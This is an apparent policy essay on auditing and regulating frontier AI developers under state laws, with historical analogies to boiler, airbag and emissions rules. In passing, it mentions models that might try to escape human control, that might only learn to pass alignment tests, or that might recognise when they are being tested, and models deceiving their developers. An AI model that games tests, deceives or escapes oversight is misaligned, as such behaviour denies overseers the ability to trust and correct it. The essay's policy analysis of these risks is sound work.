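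Jurkovic and colleagues at METR called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much more access when it examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.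 Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had previously accepted a conclusion but not the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, though outside evidence that appeared after the report did support it.

These reviews give regulators a reason to check more than the final rating. METR agreed because the models weren't yet capable enough, and that reassurance gets weaker with every new model. Strong alignment training or good monitoring might still protect the public when models become more capable, but METR wasn't persuaded by the evidence for either. The reviews also arrive late. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the risk as of July, and a month before their review came out, METR had already published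 a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR's *Updates*.

Regulators who rely on public reports also know less than the reviewers, because the state laws let developers redact what they publish. An official who read only the public version of Anthropic's report would have thought more highly of the company's monitoring than METR did. To review the report as METR did, a state would need the unredacted version and someone able to judge it.

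Ajeya Cotra thinks even this would come too early (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face but was writing in a personal capacity, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks the companies' claims are too general to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more of the underlying evidence.

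Testing only at release also misses models that a company is already using internally. In a pilot covering February and March 2026, METR instead examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) later judged that periodically assessing a whole company looked much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The state laws already require regular summaries of risks from internal use, so periodic company-wide assessments would fit them better than a single test on release day.

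### What governments test

Government testers have access that outsiders don't. CAISI has agreements to test unreleased models from five large American developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's models. The British institute is not a regulator and can't block a release. The American agreements are voluntary, and none of the three state laws requires a developer to sign one.

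Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains the procedure in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. National security agencies must build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They must then design a framework through which a developer may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access to the model up to 30 days before release.

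Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) welcomes this as the start of a workable system but criticises the order for not making it mandatory. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* complains instead that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

Events that summer support the think tank. Export controls imposed ten days after Trump signed the order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably volunteer. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, 2026) therefore treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no licence requirement.

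The order is public and gives the benchmark's subject and the basic procedure, but the benchmark itself is classified and the administration has not published the finished framework. Conner wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access that makes its tests useful.

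It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on a public benchmark and attackers could learn from it. But that doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. Exam boards hide their questions but still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals process. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Developers who complain that state laws lack clear standards have a stronger complaint against the order, because the text of SB 53 is at least public.

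The federal benchmark would not solve the states' problem even if it were public and accurate, because it covers only cyberattacks. It does not measure the risks from biological weapons or from models that escape control.

### What imperfect tests can support

Defenders of the state laws can accept nearly all these criticisms, because a developer can explain how it tests, publish the results and report serious incidents even if its tests have a wide margin of error.

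Imperfect tests have already affected what companies do. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has very strong biological safeguards partly because it saw "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Anthropic also kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, although it judged that the model hadn't reached CB-2.

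Publishing the results also lets other people find the flaws. MCNAIR could criticise the CB-2 decision because Anthropic had published its reasoning. Incident reports depend even less on good tests, because they describe something that has already happened.

The weakness of this reply is that a bad test can do harm by reassuring people. A developer could run a small, easy test, find no danger and publish the result, which many readers would take as proof of safety. The state laws ban misleading statements, but an honest account of a weak test might not break that rule.

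Legislators could reduce this danger without waiting for an agreed pass mark. They could require a developer that reports a reassuring result to say how many people took part, how long they had, whether the model's safeguards were off, whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and how large an effect the test could have missed. Developers already have most of this information when they write their reports.

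## Who could audit a developer, and against what?

An outside auditor can already check whether a developer keeps its own safety promises, because the promises serve as the criteria. Judging whether those promises are adequate is much harder, because there is no agreed standard for adequacy and few people have the skills to assess it. Illinois mainly requires the first kind of audit, while federal proposals and a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies go further.

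### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. The audit is limited to Section 10, which covers the framework and whether the developer follows it, the transparency reports on new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

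The audit covers only part of the law, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole law. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in sections outside the audit, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported an incident within 72 hours. The auditor would still look at how the developer handles incidents, because the developer's framework has to cover that.

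Illinois doesn't license AI auditors. The developer chooses one and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had worked with such specialists could qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the statute doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. Since 2002, federal law has barred auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

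The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may set security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting notes and copies. These rules are reasonable for documents that might help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for the auditor to go back and check a doubtful point.

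The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the audit's methods and the information they reviewed. If a developer received its report on 1 October 2028, it would have until 31 October to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

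State officials may see no more than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it in a lawsuit. But an official deciding whether to sue would usually start from the developer's redacted version.

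The statute also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor would have little to examine early in 2028, and some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

In the earlier example, a developer's new model gives amateurs some help with growing a dangerous virus. What the company had promised would determine how much an auditor could say about its decision to release the model.

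| Promise in the framework | Could an auditor tell whether the developer kept it? | What would the auditor need to judge whether the promise is good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| To run a named virology test before every release | Yes, from test records and release dates | Evidence that the test measures real danger |
| To hold back any model that gives amateurs "substantial" help | Only in clear cases | An agreed measure of help, and a limit |
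| "We may also solicit external expert input" | No, because the company can't break it | An agreed minimum for outside review |

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the third promise, an example of vague wording in published frameworks. A developer that wrote its whole framework this way would easily pass its audit.

Two parts of the Illinois audit require some technical judgement. An auditor who checks all of Section 10 has to consider whether the developer made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If the company has announced that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor must at least ask whether the tests supported that claim. The auditor must also assess internal controls, a term that DLA Piper notes the statute doesn't define. It might cover only who approves a release and whether that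 person has the authority to stop it, or it might also include whether the company's monitoring works.

### The objection from Schruers and the trade groups

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill. They called its audit premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. Later, in December, CCIA's Matt Schruers objected that legislators must first define an audit.

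The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak. It says that Illinois requires auditors only to check whether a developer follows its own framework, that the 2028 start date leaves enough time to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop expertise and methods. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give auditors practice.

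The reply about compliance answers most of Schruers's objection, but the trade groups are right that the audit method is unclear. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, that phrase refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which are of little use for checking a virology test. Accountants can use the profession's broader attestation standards to examine whether a company has met other requirements, provided the criteria are objective and measurable. Many promises in safety frameworks are neither, so an accountant who followed those standards might have to decline part of the work.

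Illinois could reduce this problem with little effort. The NYU centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency could advise auditors to list every promise that was too vague to check. That would embarrass developers who made vague promises, and nobody would have to decide how safe a model should be.

Keith reported a different worry from Utah's Doug Fiefia, who said his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Better standards would only partly solve this problem, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient wherever a standard leaves room for judgement. A state could assign the auditors instead. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it could have collected audit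 fees the same way.

### Why only Illinois kept its audit

California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which also required audits, so Scott Wiener had good reason to offer him a less demanding bill.

New York's bill had an audit requirement too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

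Illinois legislators had been considering audits before SB 315 passed. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a separate bill that combined frontier safety with child protection, also provided for third-party audits of large developers. The trade groups opposed SB 315, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their endorsement probably mattered a great deal, because a trade group can't easily argue that an audit is impossible when two of the companies facing it are willing to undergo it. Legislators also made the audit requirement easier to accept by delaying it to 2028 and not including any power to block a release.

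OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reason to support audits, since both already publish frameworks and work with outside testers. A compliance audit would therefore mean less extra work for them than for a competitor that does neither. They disagree about stronger checks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the outside evaluator in OpenAI's federal proposal could not block a release. Eight days after OpenAI published that proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

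### Who could do the work

METR has come closest to auditing a frontier developer. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went further than a compliance check, but they depended on the company's permission. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to see the necessary material, although the developer could still redact the published report.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their developers and users. It has the technical expertise that Illinois wants, but testing a model is only part of auditing a developer. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI, which people might reasonably see as a conflict of interest if it audited OpenAI.

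The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, promotes audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, arguing that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he argued for auditing the organisations that build AI instead of individual models. This suits the Illinois law because its auditors must mainly check how a company behaves.

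AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target, enough to pay for 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. It has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit can provide. Given its budget and focus on research, AVERI may develop audit methods more than it carries out audits.

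AVERI's funding shows how hard it is for an auditor to be independent in such a small field. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. The Decoder reports that its donors include employees of AI companies, who according to Brundage "know where the bodies are buried". These donors may well want more scrutiny of their employers, but some probably own shares in them. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurance startup that could benefit if audits became common. An auditor with the same funding would have to explain it under the Illinois rules, though none of this shows that AVERI is biased.

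Large accounting firms, by contrast, have thousands of staff and long experience of checking internal controls, but they would need to bring in specialists in AI safety. They already see AI safety as a source of business. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) advised company boards on AI oversight on behalf of the accounting firm EY in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. A firm that sells such advice to a developer should not then audit the controls it recommended.

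Certification bodies already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers themselves, including the competence of their auditors, and national accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. This comes closest to the established system that Schruers wants, and frontier developers have used part of it. Anthropic, for example, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. But accreditation only shows that a certifier can judge a company's management system, which doesn't include judging a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

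CAISI, the federal testing centre, has better access to unreleased models than most private bodies, but it would be an awkward choice as an auditor. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI is not independent of industry, because it works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI also concentrates on national security, while an auditor must check all of a developer's promises.

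### How many auditors would Illinois need?

A rough estimate suggests that a few dozen people could do all the compliance audits. The number of large developers is still uncertain, so the table covers five, ten and fifteen. Illinois will publish a list of those that register from 2027. The assumption is that a compliance audit takes six people four months, or two person-years. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate would take longer, say twelve people for six months, or six person-years. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 people over two years implies about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

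| Large developers | Full-time auditors for compliance | Total cost per year | Full-time auditors for adequacy | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $4.6 million | 30 | $13.9 million |
| 10 | 20 | $9.3 million | 60 | $27.9 million |
| 15 | 30 | $13.9 million | 90 | $41.8 million |

AVERI's planned staff could do seven compliance audits a year, or only two of the larger assessments, if they did nothing else. The time estimates are guesses, and a developer with poor records could take much longer to audit. But even if each compliance audit took three times as long, ten developers would need only 60 auditors, many of whom could be accountants or lawyers working alongside a few AI specialists.

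There is a more serious shortage of people who can judge biological tests, model behaviour and computer security and who have no ties to the company they are auditing. Many people with these skills work for a frontier developer or used to, and some former employees still hold shares. Because there are so few developers, an auditor that lost one client could lose a tenth or more of its market. Higher fees would attract more people, but would also make each client more valuable to the auditor and harder to criticise.

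On these assumptions, one compliance audit would cost about $930,000. That is 0.19% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large, but more than half of the $1.65 million cost of complying with one state's rules in the earlier example. It is also close to the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money might be tempted to skip its first audit, although skipping the second could bring a fine of up to $3 million.

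### Licensed auditors

Some legislators want the government to license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing would let officials reject unqualified auditors and remove those that were too lenient.

California's SB 813 began as an early version of this idea, proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits over harm. That protection could have persuaded companies to volunteer, but it would also have given them a strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Legislators later turned to a commission on audit standards instead. Virginia's more cautious SB 384 only tells officials to study whether an IVO system would work (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*).

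Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, IVOs licensed by CAISI would have checked twice a year whether each large developer complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The director of CAISI could have asked for extra assessments. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft, separates these two jobs, as the table shows.

| Scheme | Developers covered | What the auditor judges | How often | Who licenses the auditor |
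|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance, plus internal controls | Yearly | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Large developers | Compliance and adequacy | Twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Compliance | Yearly | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | Adequacy | Continuously | Commerce Department |

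Separating the jobs makes sense because a compliance audit needs fewer specialists. The hardest work would fall on the largest developers, which can best afford it. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Illinois does not require its auditors to warn the state of anything.

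The FRONTIER Act is also meant to define what an IVO would judge developers against. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the benchmark as risk mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more a goal than a standard, and two competent IVOs could weigh the same evidence differently. A private company paid by the developer would then be deciding a question of public risk that legislators had left open.

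The Commerce Department's rules on IVOs and frameworks could narrow that disagreement. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry. The reports could reveal that the market was lenient, but only after developers had begun to rely on it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company uses internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities, their biological, chemical and cyber risks, and whether they break into other systems. An internal team then checks the controls, an outside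 auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House and the companies agreed on some. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with one.

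The companies will therefore have auditors a month before they have the standards. An auditor can spend that month learning how the company works and reading its existing framework, but it can't yet judge whether the company meets its minimum standards. Hiring the auditor first also creates a conflict of interest if the company asks it to help write the standards, since the auditor would later be judging its own work. Companies could avoid this by having one firm advise on the standards and another do the audit.

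Even in February, each auditor will work from standards the company has set for itself. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, but there is no deadline for finishing them. Auditors also have a harder question to answer under the Accord than under the Illinois law. A developer can carry out every control it promised without those controls working, and an auditor would need technical tests to find that out.

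The Accord weakens the trade groups' claim that auditing is premature. Google and Meta, both members of CCIA, agreed to hire outside auditors about three months after signing it, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months. But the Accord's terms are easier on companies, which can agree on the audit's scope with their auditors and face no fine for a poor result. In Illinois, an auditor who finds a broken promise must include it in a report that goes to the Attorney General.

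## Must technical standards come before safety laws?

Legislators need a reliable test before they can fairly punish a developer for failing it, but not before they require companies to report accidents or publish their plans. The histories of steam boilers and car exhausts show that better standards or technology can follow a law. In both cases, though, people could measure the harm, which is much harder to do with frontier AI.

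### The argument for waiting

People who want standards first can set out their case like this:

1. A duty that nobody can measure is arbitrary, because a company can't tell whether it has complied and officials can punish whomever they like.
2. Early rules fix immature methods in place, because companies and regulators build their work around them.
3. Companies facing premature rules put effort into paperwork that they could have put into safety.
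4. Legislators should therefore wait until experts have agreed on how to measure the danger.

The point about measurement is an objection to laws that set a minimum test score, but not to laws that require reporting an incident within 72 hours. So the conclusion is too broad, even if all three premises are true.

The worry about locking in bad methods is reasonable, but it applies to standards as well as laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that the first harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act will set precedents that are hard to reverse. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), which is about quantum technology, also warns that standards can contain premature choices. If legislators wait for a standards committee, the committee may lock in a bad method instead.

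### The argument for acting first

The opposing argument concerns incentives and information:

1. Companies have little reason to finish a standard that would restrict them, and standards bodies depend heavily on those companies' experts.
2. Much of the evidence a standard needs, such as accident records and test results, belongs to companies that don't have to share it.
3. A law can set a deadline and make companies hand over the evidence.
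4. Legislators should therefore begin with duties that companies can already carry out, and tighten them as standards appear.

Scott Wiener relied partly on this reasoning when he told Zoe Lofgren that a legislature waiting for complete clarity would never act. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom had requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047. They agreed with Lofgren that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science but concluded that California should adopt "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for later rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) likewise recommends developing law and technical methods together, partly because regulatory certainty can encourage technical progress.

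Salib adds that open-ended legal duties have some advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. A company with a duty to act reasonably can switch to a better test as soon as someone invents one, instead of having to keep running a test named in the law.

The weak point in this argument is that a deadline doesn't make a scientific problem easier. The EU set deadlines for its AI standards, missed them and postponed the law. Companies can also hand over a lot of information that doesn't help anyone write a standard.

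### Steam boilers

People who want to wait for technical standards before passing safety laws can cite steamboats as an example. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) reports 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people. Legislators made owners and captains responsible for their boilers, but neither group knew how to prevent explosions, and accidents remained common.

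By the end of the century, engineers understood boilers better. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company wrote a set of standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook's history of boiler regulation in California, still reports 300 to 400 violent explosions a year in the early 1900s, with 400 to 500 deaths. A voluntary standard had existed for more than a decade by then, so the lack of one can't have been the whole problem.

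On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts (*The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, in the insurer's magazine *The Locomotive*, April 1905). The explosion and the fires that followed killed 58 people and injured 117, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A manager at the insurer, the Hartford company, blamed a defect that he thought nobody could have found.

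Massachusetts passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907, according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published detailed requirements in 1908. These requirements included a pressure limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, which an inspector could check with a gauge.

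Ohio drafted its own boiler law in 1911, and other states and cities wrote theirs. Cook says a boiler had to meet the requirements of each state where it was used, which was difficult and expensive for manufacturers. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, said he had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps.

This patchwork was much worse than the one AI developers face today, because a boiler maker had to change the boiler itself to satisfy another state. AI developers can usually send another state the same document.

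ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a common boiler code. Its members included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control of boiler design, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. ASME finished the code in 1914 and published it in 1915, about eight years after Massachusetts passed its law.

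States then began to adopt the code. California's industrial safety commission put the whole text into its orders, which took effect on 1 January 1917. Western manufacturers had feared that eastern competitors would take over the market. Cook says California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. The war and the growth of California's economy may explain some of this, but the code didn't ruin the company.

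Even then, the rules were not completely uniform. In 1921, most of the states in Cook's comparison used ASME's code for new boilers, but Massachusetts still used its own rules. Under both, inspectors used a factor of safety of 5, which means the highest pressure an owner could use was one-fifth of the pressure that would burst the boiler. Massachusetts was the first state to regulate and was slow to give up its own text, which is some evidence for the worry about early rules.

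States also differed on old boilers. For a boiler more than 20 years old with a type of joint called a lap seam, Ohio required a safety factor of 4.5, California 5.5 and Massachusetts 6. If such a boiler would burst at 600 psi, its owner could run it at up to 133 psi in Ohio, 109 in California and 100 in Massachusetts.

Most regulators required these higher factors for lap seams because the seams could hide cracks from inspectors. AI developers can similarly apply safeguards before tests show that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

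In December 1919, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the ASME code consistently. Its aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924, manufacturers had put the board's stamp on 20,000 boilers.

Both objections to state AI laws were therefore true of boiler laws in 1911. The states had conflicting rules, and there was no common code. The state laws gave manufacturers a strong reason to want one, because complying with a single code was cheaper than getting 22 stamps. But ASME could write the code in a few years because engineers already knew a lot about boilers. The society had published its first method for testing them in 1884, and by 1920 the Hartford company's inspectors had carried out more than 3.8 million internal inspections. Much of the data came from an insurer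 that wanted to avoid paying claims, not from reports required by law.

Insurers can sometimes produce a standard without a law requiring it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to write electrical and fire safety standards and test products against them. Building codes and courts later began to rely on those standards. The same approach might work for ordinary losses from AI agents, if the standards changed much faster. It is less promising for catastrophes, because insurers have few past claims to learn from and one disaster could cost more than they could pay.

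### The crash-test dummy

Cars provide the clearest example of a missing standard stopping a safety rule. A 1966 federal law let the government set safety standards for new vehicles, but each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms".

In 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule on passive restraints, in practice airbags, which protect people in a crash automatically. At most 30% of people wore lap belts, and at most 5% wore a lap belt with a shoulder harness. From August 1975 every new car would have had to protect a dummy in each seat in a set of crash tests, including a head-on crash at 30 miles an hour.

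Carmakers challenged the rule in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*. In December 1972, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their broadest argument, which was that the agency could require only technology that already existed. The judges said Congress had passed the law to make the industry improve, so the agency could require devices that still needed development.

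But the court struck down the part of the rule that specified the dummy. The specification allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, and its stiffness affected the forces on the head. The chest and head could vary too. A carmaker could therefore pass its own test and fail the government's with an identical car. NHTSA had admitted that the specification was incomplete and promised a better one.

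In the meantime, the agency had offered to overlook a failed test if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused the failure. The court called this offer "illusory" because it depended on officials' opinions. It held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions and rely on instruments instead of human judgement. The court delayed the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA specified a proper dummy, and left the rest of the standard in force.

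One of the three judges, William Miller, dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant measurable, and that the agency could make carmakers help develop the test along with the airbag. He also pointed out that the dummy was required to stay inside the car in a rollover. Anyone could check that by looking, yet it would fail the majority's definition because it needed no instrument. Miller had the better argument about the definition, but the majority was right about the dummy, because a carmaker can't design for a crash test whose result depends on which neck the tester buys for the dummy.

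NHTSA created new dummy specifications in 1973, according to Rhule's account for the agency, so filling the gap in the standard took about a year. Airbags didn't become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s, but most of that delay had other causes. The court in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* later wrote that the 1972 rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress".

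*Chrysler* doesn't make the state AI laws invalid. The court was applying the word "objective" in a federal statute about cars, and it chose not to decide whether the rule was also too vague under the Constitution. SB 53 doesn't use that word or set a passing score. But the case shows the problem a stricter law would face. Differences in software and computing time can change a model's score, much as a different neck could change a crash-test dummy's results. A state that banned models above a certain score would have to specify the test in far more detail than anyone has managed so far.

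### Car emissions

Carmakers had a test for exhaust fumes but no device that could pass it. In the 1960s California waited for the technology, requiring pollution controls only after several developers had shown that they could meet a set level at a reasonable cost. This gave carmakers a reason not to meet that level. The federal government accused them of conspiring to keep clean technology off the market, and they settled the case in 1969 by agreeing to stop certain kinds of cooperation, as a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare describes.

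Congress took the opposite approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars and let carmakers choose how to achieve it. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a basic catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases, by the late 1950s. But carmakers began serious work on improving it for mass production only after the Act passed.

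They did not meet the original deadlines. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) counts three extensions by Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Congress changed the dates again in 1977.

| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year after three extensions | Outcome of the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1978 | Same limit, from 1980 |
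| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1978 | Same limit, from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1978 | Limit relaxed to 1.0, from 1981 |

Carmakers still had to meet looser interim limits, and most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. The Act succeeded more slowly than Congress had planned, and only partly for nitrogen oxides. Critics can fairly say that Congress guessed the dates badly, but the policy of waiting had produced much less in the 1960s.

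The deadlines also produced information. The EPA could suspend the limits for a year if carmakers were unable to meet them, so it had to find out what was feasible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the agency's hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975. This is good evidence that early duties generate data, but the EPA had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because engineers could measure pollution in grams per mile, even if some of the instruments needed more work.

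Industry claims that a rule is impossible to meet deserve some scepticism. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that carmakers typically oppose emission rules as too costly or technically infeasible, and that in most cases regulators phase the rules in or the effect on prices is modest. The study's sponsor is a regulator, and rules that carmakers couldn't meet may never have become final. Still, the carmakers' record is a reason to ask AI companies for evidence when they say a duty is impossible.

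### When can law come first?

The cases differ in what was missing when the government acted.

| | Boilers, 1907 | Crash protection, 1971 | Emissions, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials count or measure the harm? | Yes, explosions and deaths | Yes, deaths and injuries | Yes, grams per mile |
| Was there a usable test? | Mostly, though some cracks were invisible | No, because dummies varied | Yes, though instruments needed work |
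| Did the safety technology exist? | Yes | Yes, but it was still in development | Only in a basic form |
| Who supplied the detail? | A state board, then ASME | A federal agency | Congress set limits and firms chose devices |
| What happened? | Conflicting rules, then a common code | A court delayed the rule | Delays, then much cleaner cars |

Missing technology delayed the emissions rules, but the lack of a test stopped the airbag rule completely until the agency supplied one. Passing a law before technical standards existed worked where people could measure the harm, someone could write the detailed rules, and officials could revise them. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compared the two cases and argued that how governments carry out such policies strongly affects whether new technology appears.

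These are only three cases, and people tend to remember the laws that worked. The steamboat laws help correct for that bias, because legislators passed them before anyone knew enough to make them effective.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

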